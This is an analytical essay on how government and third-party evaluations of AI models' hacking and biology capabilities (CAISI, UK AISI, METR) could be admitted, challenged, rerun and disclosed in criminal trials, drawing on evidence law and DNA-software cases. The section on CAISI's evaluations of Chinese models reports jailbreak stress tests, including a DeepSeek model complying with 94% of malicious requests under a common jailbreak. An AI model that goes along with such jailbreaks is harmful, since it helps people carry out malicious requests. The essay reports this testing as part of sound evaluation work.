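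Payment affects how far a jury should believe an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Even an unpaid evaluator such as Transluce depends on the company for access. These pressures would mostly make an evaluator too lenient, so a finding of danger from an evaluator the company had chosen would be persuasive. A reassuring finding would help the defence less, particularly if the company had restricted what the evaluator could see.

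### Would companies stop looking?

If prosecutors can use a company's tests to convict it, its lawyers may advise it to test less. In June 2025, METR acknowledged that having to share information about risks could give developers a reason to avoid discovering them, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The threat of prison is a stronger reason than publicity, but there is no direct evidence of how AI companies would respond to it.

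Companies would still do some testing, because they need to know what they are selling and their customers ask. They would be more likely to cut optional experiments, such as two more weeks of work on a scaffold, and to write less frankly. Staff who now write "we think it can do this" might say it by phone instead. The effect would be worse if knowingly possessing a model with a forbidden capability were a crime, because a test that found the capability could turn lawful possession into a crime by giving the company that knowledge.

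One response is to make testing compulsory. Skipping a required test could then be an offence, and a prosecutor could easily prove it. But thoroughness is much harder to enforce. A company could run every required test with a basic scaffold and few attempts, and so miss capabilities that a determined attacker would find.

Another reply is that deliberate ignorance is no defence. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court drew on criminal law to hold that a defendant knows a fact if they believe there is a high probability that it exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who cancelled a hacking test after seeing worrying early results might meet this description, but one who never thought of running the test would not. The doctrine establishes only the defendant's knowledge, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the model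 had the capability. If the company had avoided testing for it, that evidence would have to come from somebody else, perhaps a government institute.

Environmental law offers a more promising model. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it promptly (now within 21 days) and correct it. The agency generally does not recommend prosecuting such a company, though it may still recommend prosecuting individuals. An AI statute could give developers a similar period to report a forbidden capability and to secure, modify or delete the model. It would also have to protect the people who ran and reported the test, because they decide how thoroughly to test.

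## How can the defence challenge an assessment by a government institute?

A prosecutor who can't rely on a company's own tests may turn to a government institute, and jurors may well trust official testers more than the company's staff. But in an American court, the prosecutor usually can't use the institute's written report against the defendant unless somebody who did the testing testifies. The defence can then ask that witness who chose the tests and who the testers answer to.

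### The institutes and their powers

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its published assessments carry the old name. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

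CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and updated versions are still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, and CAISI tests their models in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) explains. By that month CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert, but only some of the results are public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to act on CAISI's findings, and that no statute sets out its duties.

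The UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but it also lacks regulatory powers.

The White House has set up a separate system for assessing hacking skill. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Its only instruction to prosecutors is to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which is a crime whatever the model can do.

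On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In November the administration declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

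The government also has compulsory powers, but CAISI does not hold them. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Transformer reports that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision. In a criminal investigation, a judge could issue a warrant for a copy of the model, which prosecutors could then send to CAISI.

### Rule 803(8) and official findings

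An institute's report is hearsay if the prosecutor offers it to prove that a model has the capabilities it describes. Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for public records, but in a criminal case only the defence can use that exception to introduce the findings of a legally authorised investigation.

Suppose CAISI reports that a model can write working attacks on web browsers. Under this exception, a customer suing the developer could show the report to the jury, but a prosecutor in a criminal trial could not. If CAISI had reported that the model failed to write such attacks, a developer on trial could use the report in its defence. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that official findings may include the investigators' opinions, so the developer could quote CAISI's conclusions as well as the test scores.

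The exception also covers things that officials observed while they had a legal duty to report them, but in a criminal case it excludes observations by law-enforcement personnel. A prosecutor might argue that a CAISI engineer who watched a model take over a server is a scientist rather than a police officer. But the prosecutor would also have to identify a legal duty to report, which is difficult when no statute describes CAISI's work. In *United States v. Oates* (1977), a federal appeals court in New York treated a Customs Service chemist as law-enforcement personnel and refused to let prosecutors introduce the chemist's report as an ordinary business record instead. Other courts have read the exclusion more narrowly, particularly for routine records.

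### The right to question the tester

The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them in state and federal courts. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the prosecution can't use a testimonial statement by someone who doesn't testify, unless that person is unavailable and the defence has had a chance to cross-examine them. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its primary purpose was to create evidence for a prosecution.

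In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a powder was cocaine, and no analyst testified. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the analysts were witnesses whom the defendant had a right to question. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing was different from ordinary accusation. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that cross-examination can expose a fraudulent or incompetent analyst. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the same laboratory, later turned out to have faked results for years, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases.

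In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drunk-driving case, the analyst who had measured the driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave, so prosecutors called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but had not taken part in or watched the test. The Court held that the colleague was not an adequate substitute because he could not answer questions about what the analyst had done or why the analyst was on leave. It noted that the colleague could have retested the blood and testified about his own result.

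In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested the drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so prosecutors called another expert, who read her notes and gave what the state called his independent opinion. Arizona argued that the notes merely explained his reasoning. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because his opinion supported the state's case only if her notes were true. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial, and said that records made for accreditation or internal quality control might not be.

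The Supreme Court does not appear to have settled that question since. In March 2025 it declined to hear *Franklin v. New York*, in which a bail agency's employee had recorded on a form that the defendant lived in the basement where police had found a gun. Prosecutors used the form to help prove that the gun was his. New York's highest court had allowed this because the form's purpose was to help a judge decide on bail. Justice Samuel Alito suggested reconsidering the whole *Crawford* approach, and Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned the primary-purpose test, so the rule may not last.

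### Teams, automated graders and early reports

CAISI's existing reports resemble the bail form in *Franklin*. CAISI wrote them to inform officials and buyers, when no federal offence depended on a model's capability, so a judge would probably not treat them as testimonial. But Rule 803(8) would still stop the prosecutor from using their findings, because that restriction depends on who offers the report, not on why CAISI wrote it.

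The purpose of such reports could change if Congress made a capability a crime and CAISI knew its results might go to prosecutors. Courts disagree about how to classify autopsy reports, which medical examiners write partly for public health and partly because a murder trial may follow. A report on a model that prosecutors had seized and sent to CAISI would be much easier to classify, because it would serve the same purpose as the cocaine certificates.

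The prosecutor would normally call the lead tester, who can describe what she saw and what she found in the logs. *Melendez-Diaz* does not require everyone who handled the evidence to appear, and Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in a later case, *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), that as many as a dozen people may work on one DNA profile. But if the test result means little unless the model had no internet access, and the lead tester relies for that fact on a report an absent colleague prepared for the trial, *Smith* probably requires the colleague to testify. Running the decisive test again with the lead tester watching would be safer, and this is easier with a preserved copy of a model than with a used blood sample.

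An American court can compel a witness living abroad to testify only if the witness is an American citizen or resident, so most of the British AISI's staff would have to agree to come. Otherwise the prosecutor could ask to question them in Britain before the trial, with the defence present.

The Confrontation Clause probably does not apply to an automated grader. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a blood-testing machine's raw data were not statements by the technicians who ran it, and a machine can't take an oath. If a model marked the answers, the defence would have to challenge the marks as unreliable expert evidence. If the prosecutor relied on statements by whoever chose the marking instructions and checked the results, the defence could still insist on questioning that person.

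### Political direction

When a tester testifies, the defence can ask about bias, which the Supreme Court treated as almost always relevant in *United States v. Abel* (1984). The defence could ask a CAISI tester about the institute's recent changes of leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, a decision that Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

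In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. If a tester who gave evidence answered to Cairncross, the defence could cite his reported role in stopping publication to question the tester's independence.

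A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News also mentions an argument that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Transformer's sources said testing continued as before. That continuity is the best answer to the charge of political direction, because none of these reports shows that an official changed a score. To seriously weaken the assessment, the defence would need an email in which an official asked for a different threshold, or evidence that CAISI dropped a test after seeing the result.

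The argument that CAISI was biased would also be stronger for some defendants than for others. Most American developers would find it hard to make, because an administration that wants American companies to succeed has little reason to exaggerate the danger of their models. Anthropic might have more success, given the reported reason for removing Burns. The argument would be strongest if the case concerned a Chinese model, even if the defendant were an American charged with possessing a downloaded copy.

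### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to study Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. In September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards) was used, against 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". A defence lawyer would quote him to the jury and ask whether the institute could have published the opposite result.

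CAISI's later work is more restrained. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 put the model about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The results on five of the benchmarks show where the disagreement comes from:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest (PUMaC) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
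| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |

DeepSeek does about as well as the others on the mathematics and science questions, but much worse on the last two tests, both of which CAISI developed. The defence would suggest that CAISI had built tests on which American models do well. CAISI replies that it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. DeepSeek also did worse on an abstract-reasoning test from an outside foundation. PortBench isn't public, so nobody outside CAISI can have trained a model on its answers. That is a good reason to trust the result, but it also means the defence can't inspect the questions.

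The 32% would be more open to challenge in a hacking case. CAISI estimated it from a subset of the 285 challenges, using a statistical method from school examinations. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and calculates the chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800, which implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. The raw hacking scores of 71% and 32% imply odds only about five times as high. Both can be right, because both models solve many of the easy tasks and fail many of the hard ones, which narrows the gap in raw scores. But the method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in mathematics, science and hacking, and the table gives the defence a good reason to doubt that assumption.

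CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, appeared after the June instruction to stop publishing. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported about 40% for Opus 4.8 on the same test. Because the two organisations got nearly the same score for Opus 4.8, a mistake by either is less likely, and a prosecutor should point this out.

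The report's authors would still need to appear in court. The report gives GLM-5.2's score on the hacking challenges as 39.3 ± 2.9 but doesn't explain the 2.9 beside the table. That number matches one standard error for 285 challenges, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The DeepSeek evaluation, by contrast, used ± for 95% intervals. The report is also dated 8 July on its cover but quotes Z.ai's stock-market value on 17 July, so somebody must have revised it after the cover date. The authors could probably explain both points quickly.

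A more serious objection is that CAISI compared models with different safeguards. It found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters running, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the published files. It did not test Z.ai's own service, which it warned might give different results. This is a fair test of what someone can do with a downloaded copy, but a poor one of what Z.ai supplies to its customers. The biology test also measured whether the models complied and in how much detail, not whether their answers were correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would have scored as dangerous, so the test could hardly prove uplift.

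CAISI disclosed all of this, along with results favourable to the Chinese developers. Publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Testers determined to discredit Chinese models would be very unlikely to use such a prompt.

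Politicians from both parties have criticised CAISI more for what it doesn't publish than for its methods. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House praising CAISI's work on DeepSeek and asking that it be allowed to publish again (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why the latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject. For a jury deciding how well a model can hack, the missing section matters only because it suggests that someone other than the scientists may decide what CAISI measures or publishes.

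All these evaluations compare models with one another. A finding that a model is "eight months behind" is useful to a trade official, but it does not establish that the model has passed a limit set by a criminal statute.

### Dependence on developers and advice to governments

CAISI tested Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help. As with METR, this dependence on the companies makes a finding of danger more believable than a reassuring one. If the case concerned a Chinese model, the defence could add that CAISI had worked closely with the model's American competitors.

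CAISI shares its results with companies partly so that they can improve their products, and a company might also claim in its defence that CAISI had approved a release. American courts recognise the defence of entrapment by estoppel for people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was lawful. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of polluting a river should have been allowed to show that official regulations had misled it. A letter from CAISI clearing a model for release might be enough for this defence, but a low score for dangerous capabilities would not, because it is not a statement about the law.

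AISI is also close to policymakers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. If an official had recommended banning a type of model and then testified that the defendant's model was of that type, the defence would suggest that the official wanted to justify the ban.

The NSA's role under the June order is more troubling for a court than either of these. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, as independent assessors. If Congress made "covered frontier model" an element of a crime, the defence would also object that the threshold was secret.

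### Lessons from crime laboratories

American courts have long relied on forensic laboratories that belong to the prosecution's side. The National Academy of Sciences' 2009 report on forensic science found that law-enforcement agencies ran most of them, and that laboratory heads often reported to the head of the agency. It recommended taking public laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors. Justice Scalia cited the report in *Melendez-Diaz* as a reason not to assume that forensic testing is neutral.

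Even honest analysts may be influenced by knowing what answer their colleagues hope for. In 2011 Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 DNA examiners a mixed sample from a real rape case, without telling them about the case. The original examiners knew about the case and had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the mixture. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the sample inconclusive.

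Testers' expectations can affect an assessment even when a program checks whether each attack succeeded, because people decide how long to keep improving a scaffold and when to stop looking for errors. A tester who expects a Chinese model to lag may stop sooner. CAISI and AISI don't work for the police, but that separation isn't a sufficient safeguard, since Dookhan's laboratory belonged to Massachusetts's public health department. Houston, which moved its crime laboratory out of the police department in 2014, later began slipping mock cases into analysts' ordinary work to check their accuracy. An AI institute could similarly give testers models under code names, including some that other teams had already assessed.

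### AISI in an English court

English law makes it easier for one tester to give evidence on a team's work. Under section 127 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, an expert can base an opinion on a colleague's statement prepared for the case, if the other side has notice. The judge can disallow this in the interests of justice, so a defence lawyer who wanted to question the person who configured the model would have to explain why that person's evidence mattered.

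English law places more duties on the expert personally. The expert has an overriding duty to the court, and the Criminal Procedure Rules also require disclosure of anything that might undermine the expert's opinion. An AISI tester would have to mention, for example, that a minister's office had pressed for a quick result or that an earlier run had failed. Working for an interested party does not disqualify a witness, though. In *R v Stubbs* (2006), the Court of Appeal allowed a bank's employee to give expert evidence about the bank's own computer system in a fraud case, and treated his lack of independence as something for the jury to weigh.

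## Can the defence rerun the tests?

The defence may need its own expert to rerun the tests, because cross-examination may show only that a mistake was possible, not that the tester made one. The expert could check whether the model had memorized the answers, whether the grading program marked failed attempts as passes, and whether a much weaker model does as well with the same tools. No criminal court is known to have decided when a defendant may rerun tests on an AI model, but courts have dealt for years with disputes over access to DNA software, and they have mostly refused it.

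### What a rerun needs

The table assumes that a government institute ran the original tests.

| What the expert needs | If the developer is on trial | If a former executive is on trial | If the defendant deployed someone else's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The defendant has it | The former employer has it | The model's developer has it |
| Scaffold | The institute | The institute | The institute, though the defendant has the software around its own product |
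| Test questions and grading method | The institute | The institute | The institute |
| Transcripts | The institute, and the defendant if the model ran on its servers | The institute, and perhaps the former employer | The institute, and perhaps the developer |
| Computing power | The defendant has plenty | The former employer, or a rented data centre | The developer, or a rented data centre |

A developer on trial therefore lacks only the institute's materials. A former executive is much worse off, because the old employer may be cooperating with prosecutors and has little reason to help. A company that built a chatbot on someone else's model usually accesses that model over the internet and has never had a copy. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, so the snapshot is the easiest item to get.

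An expert who gets only some of these items may not be able to reproduce the result. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Houston teachers over a program that rated them by their pupils' test scores. The teachers' expert saw some of the source code but couldn't replicate the ratings, because each teacher's rating depended on data about all the others. Similarly, a hacking score depends on the scaffold and the grader as well as the model.

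The transcripts are the easiest thing to hand over and may be the most useful. An expert can read them and find a hint from a human, a leaked answer or a wrongly marked attempt without rerunning the tests. A new run is harder to interpret because scores vary by chance.

Running a large model also requires expensive specialised chips. A defendant who can't afford an expert can ask a federal judge for public money, but a request for more than a few thousand dollars normally needs a more senior judge's approval.

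### What prosecutors must hand over

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets defendants inspect and copy items in the government's possession that are material to preparing the defence or that the prosecutor plans to use at trial. Defendants can also get reports of scientific tests and, since December 2022, a complete statement of each prosecution expert's opinions and the reasons for them. If prosecutors seized a model and had CAISI, the US institute, test it, the defence should therefore get the report and a chance to examine both the scaffold and the model. In *Barnard v. Henderson* (1975), where the evidence was a bullet, a federal appeals court held that due process entitles a defendant to have an expert examine critical evidence about which experts could disagree.

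Under Rule 16, a defendant who asks for the government's test results and receives them must, if the prosecutor asks, hand over any results the defence plans to use at trial. The defence can usually keep an unfavourable rerun private if the expert who ran it doesn't testify.

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must also disclose evidence that favours the accused and could affect the verdict or the sentence. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended this duty to evidence known to others acting on the government's behalf in the case. If CAISI had tested the model with 20 scaffolds and it had crossed the legal threshold with only one, the other 19 results would probably be *Brady* material. But *Brady* covers favourable evidence that already exists. Nobody knows whether a rerun will favour the defence until somebody does it, so Rule 16 is the better basis for demanding the model itself.

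Both duties are less certain if the tests had nothing to do with the prosecution. If CAISI had tested the model a year earlier to advise the Commerce Department, prosecutors could argue that CAISI was not part of the prosecution team. Records from AISI, the British institute, are even harder for the defence to get. American prosecutors can request them under a treaty on legal assistance, but defendants can't.

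In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the accused. Investigators must also pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect. A defence lawyer could argue that checking the test against a weaker model is a reasonable line of inquiry.

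### Subpoenas to companies outside the case

A former executive would need a subpoena under Rule 17 to get the model from an old employer. Courts generally apply the standard from *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which a prosecutor sought President Nixon's White House tapes. The party asking must show that the material is relevant and admissible and that the request is specific. *Nixing Nixon*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, points out that defendants have to show the contents and admissibility of evidence they have never seen. Prosecutors rarely have this problem, because they can use search warrants and grand jury subpoenas.

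Whether this standard should apply to defendants is unsettled. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) cites a petition arguing that *Nixon* expressly left open what a defendant must show to get documents from a third party. The Supreme Court denied the petition.

The committee has proposed an amendment to Rule 17 that would help defendants slightly. The amendment, which the committee's 2026 report describes as an "incremental change", would write into the rule a somewhat looser version of the *Nixon* standard than some courts have applied. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers had wanted more, but its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 17* (2026) called the proposal an improvement overall. The proposal went to the parent committee in June 2026. Even if it passes every later stage, it is unlikely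 to take effect before December 2027.

A request for "all safety evaluations" would probably fail under either version as too vague. A request for the exact model version that CAISI tested on a given date would be specific enough, but admissibility would still be a problem. A jury couldn't interpret a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The defence wants them to create new evidence, and a strict judge might hold that Rule 17 doesn't cover that. The rule also covers handing over things that already exist, so it is unclear whether a judge could use it to make a company let a defence expert run tests on the company's computers.

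### Source code in *Chubbs* and *Pickett*

In 2012 prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old in Long Beach, California, in 1977. One laboratory matched his DNA to a profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share. Prosecutors then sent the evidence to Cybergenetics, which makes the TrueAllele program. The company reported that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer wanted the source code to find out how the program had reached such a different figure. The trial judge ordered Cybergenetics to produce it, and when the prosecutors refused to hand it over, he excluded the TrueAllele results.

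The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *Chubbs*. Because the code was a trade secret, Chubbs had to make a "particularized showing" that it was relevant and necessary to his defence. His expert had called the code the only satisfactory way to check the analysis but had not explained how he would use it. The defence already had manuals, patents and published articles. Cybergenetics had also offered to run TrueAllele on a limited set of the defence's own data but wouldn't provide a working copy, which cost $60,000. The judges added that the right to confront witnesses did not give Chubbs access to privileged material before trial.

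The decision is unpublished, so Californian lawyers generally can't cite it. But in 2018 another Californian appeal court told a trial judge to withdraw an order to hand over the rival program STRmix, along with its code and its maker's internal validation studies, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018).

Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and received a sentence of seven years and eight months, according to slides by Cybergenetics (2022). The slides also compare TrueAllele's result with those of eight other methods or program versions on the Chubbs data. Their likelihood ratios ranged from 10,000 to about 1.2 quintillion. Cybergenetics has an interest in this comparison, but it suggests that a defendant's retest with different tools may greatly weaken the evidence without pointing to anyone else.

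New Jersey's Appellate Division took the opposite view in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let his expert read the code under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. The program has about 170,000 lines, and the company's founder estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

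Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, explained that a rigorous review required him to compile and run the code as well as read it. The court ordered access to the code and to records of its design, testing, bugs and changes, under a protective order to keep them confidential. Trial judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's secrets; and any other relevant facts.

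The New Jersey judges gave great weight to what reviewers had found in similar programs. Adams had examined the code of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool and found that it did not implement the method its makers had validated. The judges also mentioned coding errors in STRmix, although STRmix (2021) responded that the supporting briefs had made some incorrect claims about the program. One of those briefs pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every validation study the prosecution relied on. The prosecutor asked the court to reconsider.

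Most courts have reached the same result as in *Chubbs*. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and the courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The standard for expert evidence made little difference. Courts refused in 12 of 13 cases under *Frye* and in all three state cases under *Daubert*, though the one federal court in the survey ordered disclosure. The three successful defendants had all argued that independent reviews of comparable software had uncovered errors, and their cases are among the more recent. Cen and colleagues think courts may be becoming more willing to order disclosure, but three cases are too few to be confident.

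A defence expert in an AI case should therefore submit a declaration like Adams's, giving a specific reason for needing the grader. A court would probably refuse an expert who wrote only "I need the grader to check the results". It would find it much harder to refuse one who wrote "The grader passed three failed attacks among the first 50 transcripts, and I need it to check the other 450".

The DNA cases also concern only part of what an AI defendant would want. TrueAllele was the instrument that examined the evidence, so its closest equivalents are the scaffold and the grader. The model is the evidence being examined, like the revolver or the swab. Courts have long let defendants examine such evidence themselves, and a prosecutor who cited *Chubbs* to withhold a seized model would be stretching a ruling about the instrument to cover the evidence.

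### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use in these disputes. The judge first compares the models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure that each side has. The request fails if the party making it could already prove its claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the other side has.

Next, the judge compares two ratios and favours the request if

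requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk.

The benefit is roughly what the party would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the holder's possible loss, weighted by its likelihood. The baseline is the least access the party needs to reproduce the elements of its "cause of action", which are the facts a claimant must prove to win a lawsuit. The holder may offer an alternative, such as supervised use, if it serves the same purpose and does not worsen the ratio.

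Suppose that supervised runs on a model are the baseline, would cost a former executive $2 million to replicate, and expose the company to an expected loss of $100,000. The ratio of replication cost to expected loss is 20. A full copy of the weights might cost $500 million to replicate, but with a 10% chance of a leak that costs the company $1 billion, the expected loss is $100 million and the ratio is 5. The judge would allow the runs and refuse the copy, which seems sensible.

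The test fits criminal cases less well. A defendant has no cause of action and doesn't have to prove anything, so whether the defendant could "prove their claim" is the wrong question. A judge could instead set the baseline at the least access needed to reproduce the prosecutor's result. The ratio also leaves out the defendant's liberty, so it is the same whether the maximum sentence is a fine or 20 years in prison. And the test's idea of proportionality comes from civil discovery, which is much broader than Rules 16 and 17.

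Cen and colleagues suggest that a company that won't reveal its secrets could instead let the jury draw an unfavourable conclusion. That works when the company is being sued, but a developer loses little from such a conclusion in somebody else's criminal trial. Excluding the result that the defence couldn't check, as the trial judge did in *Chubbs*, would protect the defendant better.

A defence expert who works on somebody else's computers needs backups. In the *New York Times* lawsuit, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspaper's side could search the training data. After they had spent more than 150 hours on the work, one machine lost their programs and search results, and each side blamed the other. The expert also needs a court order that nobody on the host's side may read the prompts, because those would reveal the defence's strategy.

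### Secret questions and dangerous answers

Testers withhold questions partly to keep the answers out of models' training data. Questions about biology and hacking are also dangerous to publish. A marking guide for a virology test may explain how to fix a failed experiment with a pathogen, and the solution to a hacking exercise may be a working attack on software that millions of people use.

These are good reasons not to publish the questions, but they don't justify keeping them from a defence expert who is under a court order. American law already has a procedure for evidence that is illegal to possess. In child-abuse cases, federal law forbids the court to give the defence copies of the images if the government gives the defendant, the lawyers and their expert ample opportunity to examine them at a government facility. In *United States v. Knellinger* (2007), a judge in Virginia ordered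 prosecutors to provide a copy anyway, because the defence experts could not realistically do their work there. An AI expert who was allowed into a secure room but had no chips to run the model on could make the same argument. (In England, the exception for criminal proceedings in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* should cover a defence expert.)

Prosecutors sometimes give up a case to protect a hacking technique. The FBI used secret code to identify visitors to a child-abuse website. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington state excluded the resulting evidence against one defendant, Jay Michaud, because the government would not let his expert see all of the code. The government dropped the charges the next year. Judges in other cases from the same operation refused to order disclosure.

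If the tests were classified, like the hacking benchmark that the president ordered in June 2026, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 would apply. The prosecutor can ask the judge for permission to withhold classified details from the defence or replace them with a summary. The defence must give notice before it reveals anything classified at trial, and the judge decides whether the information is relevant and admissible. The judge can accept a substitute only if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the government still refuses to release something the judge considers necessary, the judge can exclude a witness's testimony, decide an issue against the government or dismiss the charge.

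A summary saying that the model solved 41 of 50 secret tasks would be a poor substitute, because the defence could not check whether the tasks were realistic or had been marked correctly. It would be much fairer to let an expert with security clearance rerun the tasks in a secure facility, though the defendant might still not be able to see them. But in *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors can't show jurors a fuller version of a classified document than the one the defendant receives. A prosecutor who wanted the jury to see the tasks would therefore have to show them to the defendant too.

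English judges can withhold sensitive material under public interest immunity. The House of Lords held in *R v H* (2004) that if the trial would be unfair without the material, the prosecutor must disclose it or abandon the case.

### When the model no longer exists

Companies often update models under the same name and withdraw old ones. A trial may start years after the tests, and the exact version tested may be gone by then. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't cover the filters and software that customers used with the models.

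If the government loses evidence, the US Constitution gives the defendant little protection. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), drivers complained that police had not kept samples of the breath they had tested for alcohol. The Supreme Court held that the police had to preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before they destroyed it and the defendant could not obtain comparable evidence elsewhere. The drivers could still challenge the machine's calibration and question the officer.

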